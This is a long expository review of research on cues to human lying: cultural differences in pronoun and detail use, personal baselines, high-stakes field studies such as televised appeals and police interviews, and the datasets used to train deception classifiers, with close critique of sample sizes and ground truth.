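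Experimenters can make the stakes feel more personal. Woodworth and colleagues describe a study by Ekman and O'Sullivan in which nursing students had to describe a film of amputations and burns as pleasant. The researchers told the students that their success as nurses would depend on their ability to deceive. This gave them a stronger reason to lie well than £1 would, but they still had permission to lie and no victim to feel guilty about.

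The choice of participants doesn't solve this problem. In *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs* (2016), offenders made nearly twice as many errors when lying as when telling the truth, and responded substantially more slowly. But they were told when to lie in a computer test, and they had no listener to convince.

Experiments that motivate liars need to motivate truth-tellers too. Woodworth and colleagues told motivated speakers that it was important to convince their partner on the topics they were lying about, but gave them no similar reason to make their truths convincing. Researchers can correct this by offering everyone the same reward for being believed, but they can't ethically reproduce an innocent suspect's fear of a wrongful conviction. To study the effects of that fear, they have to use real cases in which independent evidence shows who lied.

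## Differences between cultures, groups and individual speakers

An experimenter can decide which speakers get a reward or time to rehearse, but not which culture they grew up in. Groups from different cultures usually also differ in language, age and what they choose to lie about, and any of these could change the direction of a cue.

### Pronouns and details in four ethnic groups

Taylor and colleagues predicted the pronoun reversal they found. They distinguished individualist cultures, which emphasise autonomy, from collectivist cultures, which put the well-being of the group ahead of personal goals. They expected individualist liars to say "I" less and "they" more because they would want to keep themselves out of the lie, and collectivist liars to say "I" more and "they" less because they would want to keep family and friends out of it.

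They made a similar prediction about details. People from individualist cultures tend to remember what they personally saw and felt, while people from collectivist cultures tend to remember relationships and what the group did. If lies lack the kinds of detail that true memories are rich in, individualists' lies should be short of perceptual details and collectivists' lies short of social ones.

In *Cross-cultural deception detection* (2014), Van der Zee, Taylor and colleagues had already argued that known cultural differences could predict how cues vary. Their early data came from only 60 people, who were White British, Arab, North African or Pakistani. According to *Cross-cultural verbal deception* (Leal, Vrij and colleagues, 2018), words about space in these data were a sign of lying among the North African and Pakistani participants but a sign of truth among the Arab and White British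 ones. This reversal is not quite the predicted one, because Arab cultures usually count as collectivist. With about 15 people in each group, it could also easily be due to chance.

The 2017 study was larger, with 80 people in each of four groups: Black African, South Asian, White European (mostly Polish) and White British. All but the White British were first-generation immigrants. Taylor and colleagues told participants that if they fooled their partner, they would earn £5 for themselves and £5 for their community centre, so that both individualists and collectivists would have a reason to try.

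For each person, the researchers calculated the percentage of words that fell into a category in the false statement and subtracted the percentage in the true one. They then tested whether this difference changed steadily from the Black African group through the South Asian and White European groups to the White British group. The table gives the strength of each trend as a correlation, without its sign.

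| Category | Change in lies from Black African to White British | Lies about experiences | Lies about opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | Fewer | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Third-person pronouns | More | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Perceptual details | Fewer | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| Social details | More | 0.25 | 0.06 |

(The published correlations for details have the opposite signs from the paper's description of them, probably because the groups were in reverse order for that calculation.)

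For lies about experiences, the two pronoun trends together were significant (*p* = 0.006), as were the two trends for details (*p* = 0.001). But a correlation of 0.15 means a speaker's group accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how lying changed their pronouns. The trend for first-person pronouns alone had a *p*-value of about 0.06.

These trends also don't show that a cue reversed direction, since a cue that only weakened from group to group could produce them too. Leal and colleagues describe the pronoun result as a reduction that was greatest in the White British group and smallest in the African one. If about 40 people per group described experiences and each person's two statements correlated at 0.5, a group's effect would have to be about 0.3 to differ reliably from zero.

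Emotion words varied with the kind of lie but not with culture. In all four groups, people defending an opinion they rejected used more positive words and fewer negative ones than when they defended their own. Hauch's overall result for negative words was the opposite. Perhaps people who feel strongly about an issue write angrily about it and can't summon the same anger when arguing for the other side.

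### Explanations other than culture

A rival explanation is that the differences come from language, since most of the immigrants were probably writing in a second language. Taylor and colleagues had no time for a formal test of English, so they compared the statements on reading level, range of vocabulary, sentence structure and coherence. None of these changed steadily across the groups. The Polish participants are further evidence against this explanation, because they were also immigrants writing in English, yet they come next to the White British in the trend.

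Choice of topic is harder to rule out. Participants wrote about whatever they liked, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that collectivists may have preferred family events and individualists personal achievements. Comparing each person's lie with the same person's truth removes the effect of a preference that shapes both statements, but not the effect of changing topic between them. For example, someone might describe a real family wedding and then invent a solo trip to keep relatives out of the lie. That person would say "I" more in the lie, as the theory predicts, but only because the topic changed.

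The 80 South Asian participants were recruited through only two community centres, as were the 80 White British participants, so a habit shared by the members of one centre could be mistaken for a cultural difference. The South Asian group was also the youngest, and the White British group was the oldest.

The researchers also didn't measure participants' values, but ordered the groups by published averages for the regions their members came from. It would be more direct to test whether the more collectivist people within each group also use more first-person pronouns when they lie. *Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods* (2023) describes experiments that did measure personal values, with participants who all spoke English as a second language. That design separates the effects of values from those of language better than a comparison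 of immigrants with native speakers does.

### Interviews in the speaker's own language

Leal and colleagues avoided the problem of second languages by interviewing British, Chinese and Arab participants in English, Chinese and Arabic. They interviewed 153 pairs of friends about a visit to a restaurant. The honest pairs had been there, while the lying pairs had stolen £10 and a data stick and claimed the visit as an alibi.

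The researchers expected no reversals because they saw no reason why memory and the wish to seem honest would affect speech differently across cultures. The results mostly matched this prediction. In all three groups, truth-tellers gave more details of every type than liars did, including spatial details. However, the study included no North African or Pakistani participants, so it didn't retest the groups in which spatial words had been a sign of lying.

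Culture affected how people spoke more than lying did. Twelve of the 16 cues differed between cultures, but only five between truths and lies. British pairs gave the most detail, which Leal and colleagues attribute to a more explicit style of communication. Someone used to British interviews could therefore mistake an honest Chinese pair for liars, even though truth tellers give more detail than liars in both groups.

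Leal and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Vrij and Winkel as an example of such a difference in baseline. Black Dutch citizens gestured more than white Dutch citizens, but liars in both groups gestured less than truth-tellers.

Interviewing people in their own language has drawbacks, because the Chinese and Arabic interviews had to be translated before anyone could code them, and each group had a different interviewer. Leal and colleagues estimate that translation lost well under 10% of the information. A small loss that affects truths and lies equally would lower a group's counts without changing the direction of a cue. Translation is more likely to distort counts of pronouns than counts of details, because Chinese speakers often omit pronouns and an English translator has to put them back.

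### Truthful speakers in a second language

Speaking a second language takes effort, as lying does, so an honest person who struggles with English might give a short, simple account that resembles a lie. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) cites *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception* (Dando, Taylor and Sandham, 2023) as evidence for this, but the data from that experiment show something different.

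Dando and colleagues interviewed 88 Hindi speakers, half in Hindi and half in English, and 48 British people in English. Truth-tellers had spent about 15 minutes in a café with a researcher. Liars had forged a signature and taken £5 from a wallet, then had ten minutes to invent a similar café visit. British coders who spoke only English counted the details in the transcripts and rated each account's plausibility on a seven-point scale.

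| Average per interview | Hindi speakers in Hindi | Hindi speakers in English | British speakers in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details, truths | 71 | 66 | 63 |
| Details, lies | 24 | 23 | 27 |
| Checkable sources, truths | 5.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Checkable sources, lies | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Plausibility, truths | 4.4 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Plausibility, lies | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

Honest people speaking their second language gave nearly three times as much detail as liars, and slightly more than honest British people. But the coders rated their accounts only about as plausible as lies told in Hindi. The gap in plausibility between truths and lies was 2.3 points for British speakers, 0.8 for Hindi speakers in English and 0.5 for Hindi speakers in Hindi. Accents can't explain this, since the coders read only transcripts. They may have found unfamiliar ways of telling a story less believable, as Dando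 and colleagues suggest.

The experiment probably understates the difficulty of a second language. The Hindi speakers were students at a British university who rated their English at 5.6 out of 7, and many preferred English to Hindi while there. Truths and lies also differed in detail by more than five standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.30 in DePaulo and colleagues' synthesis. Poor English might shrink a difference that large, but would hardly reverse it. A second language could matter more where honest people have less to describe.

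People's accuracy at detecting lies across cultures offers some indirect evidence about whether cues reverse. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (Papantoniou, Papadakos et al., 2021) lists three studies in which people judged whether speakers from their own culture and from another were lying. They were right 56%, 54% and 59% of the time within their own culture and 49%, 51% and 51% across cultures. If they had relied on cues that fully reversed, accuracy across cultures should have been about 44%, 46% and 41%. Accuracy close to 50% suggests that the cues they used stopped working, or that some reversed while others did not.

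### The same essays in four countries

Papantoniou and colleagues analysed 11 collections of true and false texts from six countries, in English, Dutch, Russian, Spanish and Romanian. Four of the collections used the same task, in which people in the United States, India, Mexico and Romania wrote an honest essay and then a deceptive one about abortion, the death penalty or their best friend. On a well-known scale of individualism, the United States scores 91, India 48, and Mexico and Romania 30 each.

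If people from collectivist cultures say "I" more and mention others less when they lie, the essays from India, Mexico and Romania should show this pattern. The table gives the share of words in each category, first for truths and then for lies.

| Country | First-person pronouns | Third-person pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| India | 4.3% to 3.8% | 4.3% to 5.6% |
| Mexico | 6.0% to 5.7% | 3.6% to 4.1% |
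| Romania | 1.5% to 1.0% | 1.3% to 1.7% |

All six differences, like those in the American essays, are in the direction that Taylor and colleagues predicted for individualists. Only the two Romanian differences and the increase in third-person pronouns in India are statistically significant.

Papantoniou and colleagues still see a possible cultural difference, because first-person pronouns were a significant cue in the American essays but not in the Indian ones. They also suggest that Indian participants may have used English, a second language for them, in much the same way whether or not they were lying. Neither explanation requires the cue to point in opposite directions in the two groups.

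Most of these essays were about opinions, and Taylor and colleagues found cultural differences only in lies about experiences, so the essays may not count against the original theory. But restricting the theory to lies about experiences makes it much narrower, and leaves it unable to explain why the Romanian liars used a third fewer first-person pronouns while writing about the same topics.

Speakers of Romanian and Spanish can usually leave out the subject pronoun, so a program that counts pronouns misses many of their references to themselves. The pronoun cue still appeared in Romanian, though the counts were small. A typical true essay contained about one and a half first-person pronouns and a typical false one less than one. The Spanish figures are less reliable because the researchers had no proper tool for finding pronouns in Spanish and relied on translated word lists.

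First-person pronouns clearly reverse direction in this study, but within the United States. "I", "me" and "my" were a strong sign of truth in the American essays and an equally strong sign of lying in a collection of hotel reviews (regression coefficients of −23 and +24, where a positive number is evidence of a lie). This is probably because the writers had different things to prove. Someone inventing a hotel stay needs to convince readers of having been there, and "I" helps with that, while someone honestly defending an opinion has good reason to write "I believe".

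### What the speaker knows

The results for spatial words only partly fit the cultural theory. These words were more common in lies in the Mexican and Romanian collections, and less common in lies when Papantoniou and colleagues combined all the texts by native English speakers. Papantoniou and colleagues describe this as agreeing with Taylor and colleagues. But Dutch-speaking Belgians also used slightly more spatial words in lies, despite scoring 75 for individualism.

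The English texts include 1,600 hotel reviews. Researchers paid online crowd workers to write the false ones, each about an invented stay at a particular hotel in Chicago. These workers gave few spatial details, such as where the lift was or what they could see from the window. The American essays are a fairer comparison with the Mexican and Romanian ones because the task was the same. In the classifier for the American essays, spatial words were evidence of a lie, as they were in Mexico and Romania. The apparent difference between cultures may therefore come largely from mixing hotel reviews with essays.

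Papantoniou and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Li and colleagues in which fake reviews written by hotel employees did not show the shortage of spatial language found in crowd workers' fake reviews. Employees can describe the corridors and breakfast room from memory and, after years of work there, may know the building better than an honest guest who stayed one night. If so, their fake reviews could even contain more spatial detail than real guests' reviews, which would reverse the cue.

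Reality monitoring can accommodate this, because the employee has real memories of the hotel and invents only the stay as a guest. The direction of the cue depends on how much relevant experience liars and truth-tellers each have, which can vary within any culture. An investigator who learned from tourists' false alibis that liars are vague about places would misjudge a burglar who had studied the building.

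Age affects both what people know and how they lie. Studies of children were outliers in Hauch's synthesis of word counts, and she mentions preliminary results showing that the effects of content criteria vary with the speaker's age. *The relationship between Japanese adults' age and self-reported verbal strategies when lying* (Tabata and Vrij, 2023) surveyed 153 people aged 18 to 73 about how they make their lies convincing. Older people reported fewer strategies, and especially fewer of those that seemed to take mental effort.

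The Japanese participants also named being ambiguous and adding irrelevant details, two strategies that had not come up in earlier studies of cultures that communicate more explicitly. If liars add enough irrelevant details, they could give more detail than truth tellers, which would reverse that cue. But these are people's own descriptions of how they lie, and nobody counted the details in what they said.

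### A few transparent liars

People within any of these groups may lie in different ways. Picornell (2013), in *Cues to Deception in a Textual Narrative Context*, found that "I", "me" and "my" indicated deception when they occurred with certain other cues, although earlier researchers had treated these pronouns as signs of truth. She concluded that a cue's value depends on how it interacts with the others. The same pronoun could therefore be a sign of truth in one speaker and part of another speaker's strategy for lying.

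Levine proposes a different kind of variation, in which most people lie without giving themselves away and a few transparent liars produce most of the average signal. Suppose that one liar in ten scores three standard deviations above truth-tellers on some cue and the other nine don't differ from truth-tellers. The average effect is about 0.25, which looks like a typical weak cue, even though each liar shows either a strong cue or none. If listeners always catch the transparent liars and guess about the rest, they will catch 55% of lies.

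This would make the results of small studies unstable. A study with 30 liars would include three transparent ones on average, but nearly one such study in five would include none or only one, and about one in six would include five or more. The cue would seem strong in some studies and absent in others. It could also seem to reverse if transparent liars give themselves away in opposite ways, for instance if some stammer and others recite a prepared speech, because the sign of the average would then depend on which two or three people were in the sample.

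Testing the idea requires several lies and several truths from each speaker. With only one lie from each, a transparent liar looks the same as someone who is always nervous.

### When every speaker has a strong cue

The average difference between lies and truths can also be zero across a group even when every speaker shows a strong cue. Suppose 100 speakers each average 10 pauses per minute when they tell the truth, with a standard deviation of 2 from one statement to the next. When they lie, half of them average 12 and the other half average 8.

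| Speakers | Truths | Lies | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who pause more when lying | 10 | 12 | +1 |
| 50 who pause less when lying | 10 | 8 | −1 |
| All 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If lies and truths are equally common and pauses follow a bell curve, a listener who knows whether a speaker pauses more or less when lying can set the cut-off halfway between that speaker's averages for truths and lies and be right 69% of the time. A listener who assumes the same direction for everyone will be right 69% of the time with the half of speakers who fit that assumption and 31% of the time with the other half, or 50% overall.

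Someone who knows only the normal rate can do better than that by treating any large departure from 10, up or down, as suspicious. With the best cut-offs, this is about 60% accurate. It works because lies are more spread out than truths, even though their averages are the same. Researchers who report only averages would miss this, so they should also compare the spread.

### When a personal baseline helps

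A personal baseline is a record of how someone behaves when telling the truth. It helps most when people differ a lot from one another but each behaves consistently. If one person normally pauses 6 times a minute and another 14, then 10 pauses a minute is more than usual for the first and fewer than usual for the second.

To learn which direction means lying, a listener needs known lies by the same person as well as the baseline. If the speaker's true effect is 1, as in the example, a listener with five known lies and five known truths will get the direction right 94% of the time. If the effect is 0.2, the same number of statements gives the right direction only 62% of the time. Getting to 95% then takes about 135 lies and 135 truths, and few people have that many verified lies on record.

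Politicians are a possible exception because journalists check so much of what they say. In *A Personal Model of Trumpery* (2022), Van der Zee and colleagues used fact-checkers' verdicts to sort tweets Donald Trump posted as US president into correct and incorrect ones, then built a model of how their wording differed. The model classified 73% of those tweets correctly, and 74% of a second set that it had not been fitted to. It outperformed linguistic models from earlier research by five percentage points.

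The accuracy on new tweets is impressive, but the gain over the other models is modest. That gain also doesn't show that any of Trump's cues reverse, since a personal model can improve on a general one just by giving more weight to the cues he shows most strongly. And an incorrect tweet is not necessarily a lie. The researchers argue that the differences in wording mean the errors were not random mistakes, but someone who sincerely believes a false claim about trade may also write about it differently from a correct announcement of a rally. The model may have partly learned the topics on which he was often wrong.

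A baseline misleads when the setting changes. Interviewers often begin with friendly questions about work or family, then compare those answers with what the person says about a crime. Suppose that being accused adds 2 pauses per minute to everything a person says. An honest speaker from the earlier example would go from 10 pauses per minute to 12, the rate at which half the speakers there paused when lying. With a cut-off of 11, the interviewer would judge 69% of that person's honest answers to be lies. A speaker who normally drops from 10 pauses to 8 when lying would be back at 10 and seem normal.

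A better baseline comes from true answers the speaker gave on a similar topic, under similar pressure, to the same listener and with the same chance to prepare. Even then, the comparison can become less reliable as the speaker repeats a lie or learns what the interviewer is looking for.

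## Lies with real consequences outside the laboratory

To study lies with serious consequences, researchers look for recordings of real suspects and witnesses. These speakers have far more to lose than a student with £1 at stake in an experiment, but nobody assigned them to lie or tell the truth. Someone has to work out afterwards who lied, and usable cases are rare. The liars may also differ from the honest speakers in ways unrelated to lying.

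### Who ends up in the sample

Random mistakes about who lied shrink the difference between the averages for liars and truth-tellers, but reverse it only if they affect more than half the speakers. If one speaker in ten in each group really belongs in the other, the difference shrinks by a fifth.

Cues are more likely to mislead when a speaker's behaviour affects whether the truth comes out. Suppose that 100 people are guilty and 100 innocent, and that half of each group seem nervous, so nervousness is not a cue to lying. The police look harder at nervous people and find proof against 40 of the 50 nervous guilty people but only 20 of the 50 calm ones. Two-thirds of the proven liars are then nervous, compared with half of the innocent people. Nervousness looks like a sign of lying even though every conviction is correct and rests on physical evidence. If the police had instead looked harder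 at people who seemed too calm, nervousness would have looked like a sign of honesty.

### Appeals for missing relatives

In *Cry Me a River* (2012), ten Brinke and Porter analysed televised appeals for the public's help by 78 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States whose relative had disappeared or been murdered. Thirty-five of them had been involved in killing the relative.

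All 35 deceptive pleaders were later convicted, but ten Brinke and Porter also required overwhelming evidence of guilt. Fourteen had confessed without retracting it, seven had led the police to the body, and in 25 cases there was forensic evidence such as tyre tracks or pollen. For 34 of the 43 honest pleaders, someone else had been convicted on equally strong evidence. In the other nine cases, the relative had died by suicide, was found alive with an abductor, or turned up with no foul play involved.

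This is unusually good ground truth for a field study, but it excludes killers who were never caught, and they may have been better liars.

Coders who did not know who was lying went through the recordings frame by frame, and LIWC counted the words. Ten Brinke and Porter expected the clearest cues in the direct appeal, where the speaker asks the missing person to get in touch, a captor to release them or the public to help. A killer who makes this appeal knows that the relative is dead. Twenty-six liars and 26 honest people made one. The table gives some of the averages, with effect sizes calculated from them.

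| Cue in the direct appeal | Honest pleaders | Liars | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 47.8 | 22.5 | −0.85 |
| Tentative words | 5.2% | 13.9% | 1.09 |
| Negative emotion words | 1.4% | 0.5% | −0.41 |
| Time spent looking away | 13.8% | 27.8% | 0.45 |
| Blinks per minute | 29.8 | 41.6 | 0.43 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The groups also differed in two facial expressions. Fifteen liars and five honest pleaders raised their eyebrows as if surprised, and 13 liars and six honest pleaders smiled or smirked. Ten Brinke and Porter think the liars raised their eyebrows in a failed attempt to show grief, because it is easy to raise the whole brow but hard to raise only the inner corners. The smiles and smirks could have shown satisfaction or been nervous laughter.

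The very brief expressions that Ekman and Friesen thought might betray a liar were rare, and about as common in honest people as in liars. The only ones that involved the whole face were expressions of sadness from two honest people.

Liars used more tentative words in their appeals, whereas Hauch found slightly fewer of them in lies (−0.13). Multiplying the averages gives roughly three tentative words in a liar's appeal and two or three in an honest one, so the percentages may differ mainly because the liars' appeals were shorter. LIWC's makers advise some scepticism about texts this short. But the liars also used more tentative words over their complete statements (8.4% compared with 4.8%, or a *d* of about 0.66), where total length did not differ significantly. The short appeals therefore probably exaggerate a difference that was real in this sample.

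Negative emotion words suggest how honest speakers' behaviour could reverse a cue. In Hauch's synthesis, highly motivated liars used many more of these words than truth-tellers (1.03). Among the pleaders, ten honest people but only three liars used any in the direct appeal. The difference in percentages is too uncertain to establish a reversal, and a longer appeal has more room for such words. Still, unlike most honest students in experiments, an honest parent whose child is missing has good reason to talk about pain and fear.

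### The 90% accuracy

Ten Brinke and Porter combined the two facial expressions, the number of words and the share of tentative words in one formula. It correctly classified 47 of the 52 direct appeals (90.4%).

That figure overstates how accurately the formula would classify new cases, because the study used the same 52 appeals to choose the cues, set their weights and test the formula. Seventeen cues were common enough in the direct appeals to analyse. Even if all 17 had been useless and unrelated to one another, a formula using the best four would have classified about 70% of the appeals correctly. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the difference in tentative words was highly significant, but it could explain much of the gap between 50% and 90%.

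The liars also differed from the honest pleaders in their relationship to the victim. Fourteen of the 26 liars were the victim's spouse or partner, and none of the 26 honest pleaders was. Anyone who classified every partner as a liar and everyone else as honest, without hearing the pleas, would have been right 77% of the time. Husbands may speak about a missing wife differently from the way parents speak about a missing child, even when both are innocent. A fair comparison needs honest husbands, and this part of the analysis had none.

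Neither of the two apparent confirmations was independent. Ten Brinke, Porter and Baker (2011) analyzed facial muscles and found that honest pleaders contracted the "grief" muscles more often, but they seem to have used the same 52 appeals. Ten Brinke and Porter also describe a one-day workshop that raised psychologists' accuracy from 46% to 81%, but the trainers taught the findings from these appeals and then tested participants on videos of the same pleaders.

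Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft (2013), in *High-Stakes Lies*, found more equivocal language, looking away, head shaking and speech errors in deceptive appeals for missing or murdered relatives than in honest ones. The equivocal language matches the tentative words in the earlier study. The two studies may well agree on gaze too. Ten Brinke and Porter concluded that their liars had maintained appropriate eye contact, but those liars looked away for twice as large a share of the time as the honest pleaders did, and a study with 26 people in each group has little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The two sets of appeals may also share some cases, since televised appeals by people later convicted of murder are rare.

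### The test on new appeals

Thirteen years later, ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception*, tried to replicate the original findings on new appeals. They published the work as a registered report, which means the journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish the study before knowing the results, so it could not reject the study because the cues failed to replicate.

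Some of the cues reappeared and others did not. UBC Okanagan News' *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* (2025) reports that the cues were much less accurate on the new cases than the old, and overall did no better than chance. The failure is severe because the task had hardly changed. The new speakers were also relatives making emotional public appeals, and some had killed the person they were appealing for.

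Chance-level accuracy suggests that the cues mostly weakened rather than all reversing. If all four had kept their strength but changed direction, the original formula would have been wrong about 90% of the time. One or two could still have reversed while the others held, because the reversed cues would offset the others. To tell which happened, researchers would need to compare each cue separately in the old and new appeals.

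Ten Brinke concludes that investigators shouldn't assume that signals from one group apply to everyone, and suggests that a more personalised approach may be necessary. That would be hard for these speakers, because a killer usually makes only one or two such appeals, and there may be no recording of the same person pleading honestly for a missing relative.

### Suspects in police interviews

A suspect often tells both lies and truths in one interview, so researchers can compare the two in the same person. In 2002, Mann, Vrij and Bull did this with recordings of 16 suspects, using passages that witnesses or forensic evidence had shown to be true or false. The suspects paused for longer and blinked less when they lied than when they told the truth, but made about as much eye contact.

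When these suspects lied, they paused longer and blinked less, which fits mental effort better than fear. They didn't match the popular image of a nervous liar who blinks and looks away. *Detecting deception via eyeblink frequency modulation* cites numerous studies in which demanding tasks reduced blinking, and treats the police interviews as evidence that lying takes effort in real life too.

People who pleaded on television for the return of a relative they had killed blinked more than honest pleaders, although the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.13). Ten Brinke and Porter had expected an increase because, in earlier work, people blinked more when they masked one emotion with another and less when they tried to show no emotion. A killer on television has to display grief, while a suspect in an interview room can try to look blank. If this explanation is right, the same person lying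 about the same murder should blink more than an honest speaker in a televised plea and less than one when trying to look blank in an interview.

Liars could also appear to blink more or less than truth-tellers depending on when the blinks are counted. In a laboratory experiment by Leal and Vrij, liars blinked rapidly just after lying. Suppose that a truth-teller blinks 20 times a minute throughout, while a liar blinks 5 times during a 30-second answer and 20 times in the 30 seconds after it. Someone who counts only during the answer gets 5 blinks for the liar and 10 for the truth-teller, but someone who counts for the full minute gets 25 for the liar and 20 for the truth-teller.

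Hand movements may vary with the speaker's experience of lying. Students in experiments tend to gesture less when they lie. Ten Brinke and Porter cite studies suggesting that offenders may gesture more, perhaps to distract the listener from a weak story. But they also report that two studies of real police interviews, including the one by Mann and colleagues, found no such difference. These interviews suggest that the students' cue disappears among real suspects, though it may still reverse for some offenders.

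### Lies and threatening questions

Even when researchers compare a person's lies with the same person's truths, the two may be about different things. A suspect has no reason to lie about owning a car but a strong reason to lie about who fired the gun. If the suspect speaks faster about the gun because the question is threatening, fast speech will look like a sign of lying.

Davis, Markus and colleagues (2005), in *Behavioral Cues to Deception vs. Topic Incriminating Potential in Criminal Confessions*, tried to separate the effect of lying from the effect of discussing an incriminating topic. They studied statements that 28 suspects made to prosecutors after police interrogation. Most had been convicted of killing someone, and almost all had admitted to less than they were convicted of. Detectives helped verify 337 short utterances, averaging about five seconds, of which 229 were true and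 108 false. Other people read the transcripts and rated how incriminating the subject of each utterance was, without knowing whether the utterance was true.

| How incriminating the subject was | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible, such as a nickname | 37 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium low, such as how the suspect knew the victim | 55 | 17 | 24% |
| Medium high, such as the victim's location | 34 | 29 | 46% |
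| Highest, such as who had the weapon | 103 | 62 | 38% |

About 84% of the lies, but only 60% of the truths, concerned subjects in the top two categories. A researcher who compared all the lies with all the truths would therefore also be comparing more threatening subjects with less threatening ones.

Several behaviours varied with the threat but not with truthfulness, including speed of speech, amount of gesturing, a soft or weak voice, and the phrase "I just". Others varied with truthfulness but not with the threat, such as repeated words, bursts of disfluency, and a prolonged shake of the head. Saying "I don't know" as part of an answer varied with both.

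Davis and colleagues suspect that the study by Mann and colleagues didn't fully control for this. Mann and colleagues tried to choose truths comparable with the lies, and left out easy ones such as names and addresses. But one of their truthful examples was about the victim's drinking, and one of their lies was about when the suspect had entered the crime scene. Part of the change in pauses and blinking could have come from the question rather than from lying.

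Unlike the other cues in the confessions, non-lexical sounds, which presumably include "um" and "uh", were associated with the truth, as pauses were in the Edinburgh treasure game. Suspects may also suppress their "ums" when lying, but then stumble in ways they can't control as easily. That would explain why repeated words were associated with lies. It would also mean that a count of all disfluencies together could be associated with either lies or truths, depending on which kind was more common.

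The confessions are weak evidence for any particular cue, though. Twelve of the 28 suspects supplied only one or two lies each, while others supplied as many as 11, so a few people's habits could have influenced the results. The suspects had also already confessed to part of the story. Someone who admits being in the room but lies about holding the gun may behave differently from someone who denies having been there.

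### Emergency calls and earnings calls

The stereotype of the nervous liar fits emergency calls better than police interviews. For *Deception Cues During High-Risk Situations* (2022), Markey, Feeney and colleagues had judges sort 86 possible cues by how well they described people who reported a homicide to 911 in the United States. In a first sample of 82 calls, deceptive callers tended to come across as more emotional, worried, nervous and self-dramatising than honest ones.

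That doesn't necessarily contradict the results from police interviews. The judges rated a general impression, whereas Mann and colleagues measured specific behaviours, and a caller can sound nervous without blinking or looking away more. The situation also differs, because a killer who calls for help may have committed the crime minutes earlier and had little time to prepare. The nervousness could come from the killing as much as from the lie. About four of the 86 cues would also be expected to show a significant difference by chance.

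Company executives who discuss quarterly results with investors have more time to prepare. In a 2012 study of these earnings calls, Larcker and Zakolyukina counted a call as deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to the accounts discussed. Chief executives in the deceptive calls used fewer anxiety words and more extremely positive ones. An executive who wants to reassure investors has to sound confident, while the killer on television has to sound distressed, so lying should change their use of emotion words in different directions.

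Ground truth is also weaker for earnings calls than for the murder cases. A correction to the accounts shows that the figures were wrong, but not that the person who presented them knew it. Even an executive who did know may have said many true things in the same call.

Scripts could also affect the cues. An earnings call usually begins with prepared remarks and continues with analysts' questions. Lawyers and communications staff may have edited the remarks, and they can remove hedges and replace "I" with "we" whether or not the figures are honest, so the prepared part should reveal less about the speaker's state of mind. The unscripted answers are more likely to show effort or evasion, but they also depend on what the analysts ask. If analysts press harder when the figures look odd, executives may hedge more because of the questions. A cue's correlation with lying could therefore have a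 different sign in studies that combine the two parts than in studies of the answers alone, even with the same executives.

### Do higher stakes make cues stronger?

The size of the field effects suggests that cues may be stronger outside the laboratory. Deceptive and honest appeals differed by around one standard deviation in length and in their use of tentative words, whereas the median effect in DePaulo and colleagues' synthesis was 0.10. Police officers also seem to do better with real suspects. Vrij (2004) describes an experiment in which 99 officers judged lies and truths from real police interviews and were right 65% of the time. The average was 55% in ten earlier studies of police officers and other professionals, most of whom had judged students lying for an experiment.

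That ten-point gain is the better evidence, because the officers had not chosen their cues to fit the recordings. But the difference that Davis and colleagues noticed could have helped the officers. If the lies were about more incriminating subjects than the truths, an officer could score above 50% by distrusting every answer that would help the suspect avoid conviction, without detecting any cue in the suspect's behaviour.

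The large effects in the appeals came from a small sample, and the cues failed on new cases when used together. Hartwig and Bond's synthesis found that lies were about equally detectable whether or not speakers were highly motivated. Higher stakes may strengthen some cues, but there is no good evidence of a large general effect.

High stakes could strengthen cues without making them more reliable. Suppose that a cue's true effect averages 0.10 across low-stakes settings, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that high stakes triple the effect in every setting. The average rises to 0.30, but the standard deviation rises to 0.75, so the effect is still negative in 34% of settings. In those settings, people who use the cue in the usual direction make more mistakes than they would at low stakes. For example, where the effect goes from −0.25 to −0.75, their accuracy falls from 45% to 35%.

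High stakes would make a cue more dependable only if they pushed it in the same direction everywhere. That is unlikely for emotional cues, because a pleader has to show grief, a suspect may try to show nothing, and an executive has to show confidence. Signs of mental effort are a better candidate, because all three have to keep a false story consistent. A good test would compare unscripted lies and truths told by the same speakers about equally threatening subjects in several of these settings. Researchers would publish the predicted direction of each cue in advance.

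## Text collections and trained classifiers

Testing a trained classifier on a new collection of lies and truths shows whether the cues it learned keep the same direction. Researchers have published many collections suitable for such tests, but a classifier can learn to detect differences in how they gathered the texts instead of who was lying.

### How researchers collect lies and truths

The simplest way to collect true and false statements is to pay people online to write them. For one English collection, each worker wrote seven true sentences and seven plausible false ones on any topic. For others, people argued for their own view on a subject such as abortion and then for the opposite view. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 289 reports in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. They found that 110 relied on such instructions without a way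 to check that people had followed them. Only 36 used tasks that let researchers verify the statements, such as describing a video.

Some text collections come from games, in which players lie without an experimenter requesting each lie. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) describes a collection from the online game Mafia, in which some players receive a secret role that requires them to deceive the rest. The collection labels everything these players wrote during a game as deceptive, although the texts average about 4,700 words and must include many true remarks. In a collection from Diplomacy, a strategy game about alliances, players marked which of their own messages were lies, and only about 5% were marked.

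Trials have higher stakes, but the labels are less reliable. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used a collection of 121 courtroom clips in which a guilty verdict counts as a sign of lying and an acquittal or exoneration as a sign of honesty. A classifier whose predictions match the jury's verdicts will score well on these clips even where the jury was wrong.

Online reviews are plentiful, but someone has to work out which are fake. The largest collection in *UNIDECOR* has 118,125 reviews, and researchers used an automatic system to identify the deceptive reviewers. A classifier can do well on this collection by reproducing that system's decisions, including its mistakes.

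### What a classifier learns from hotel reviews

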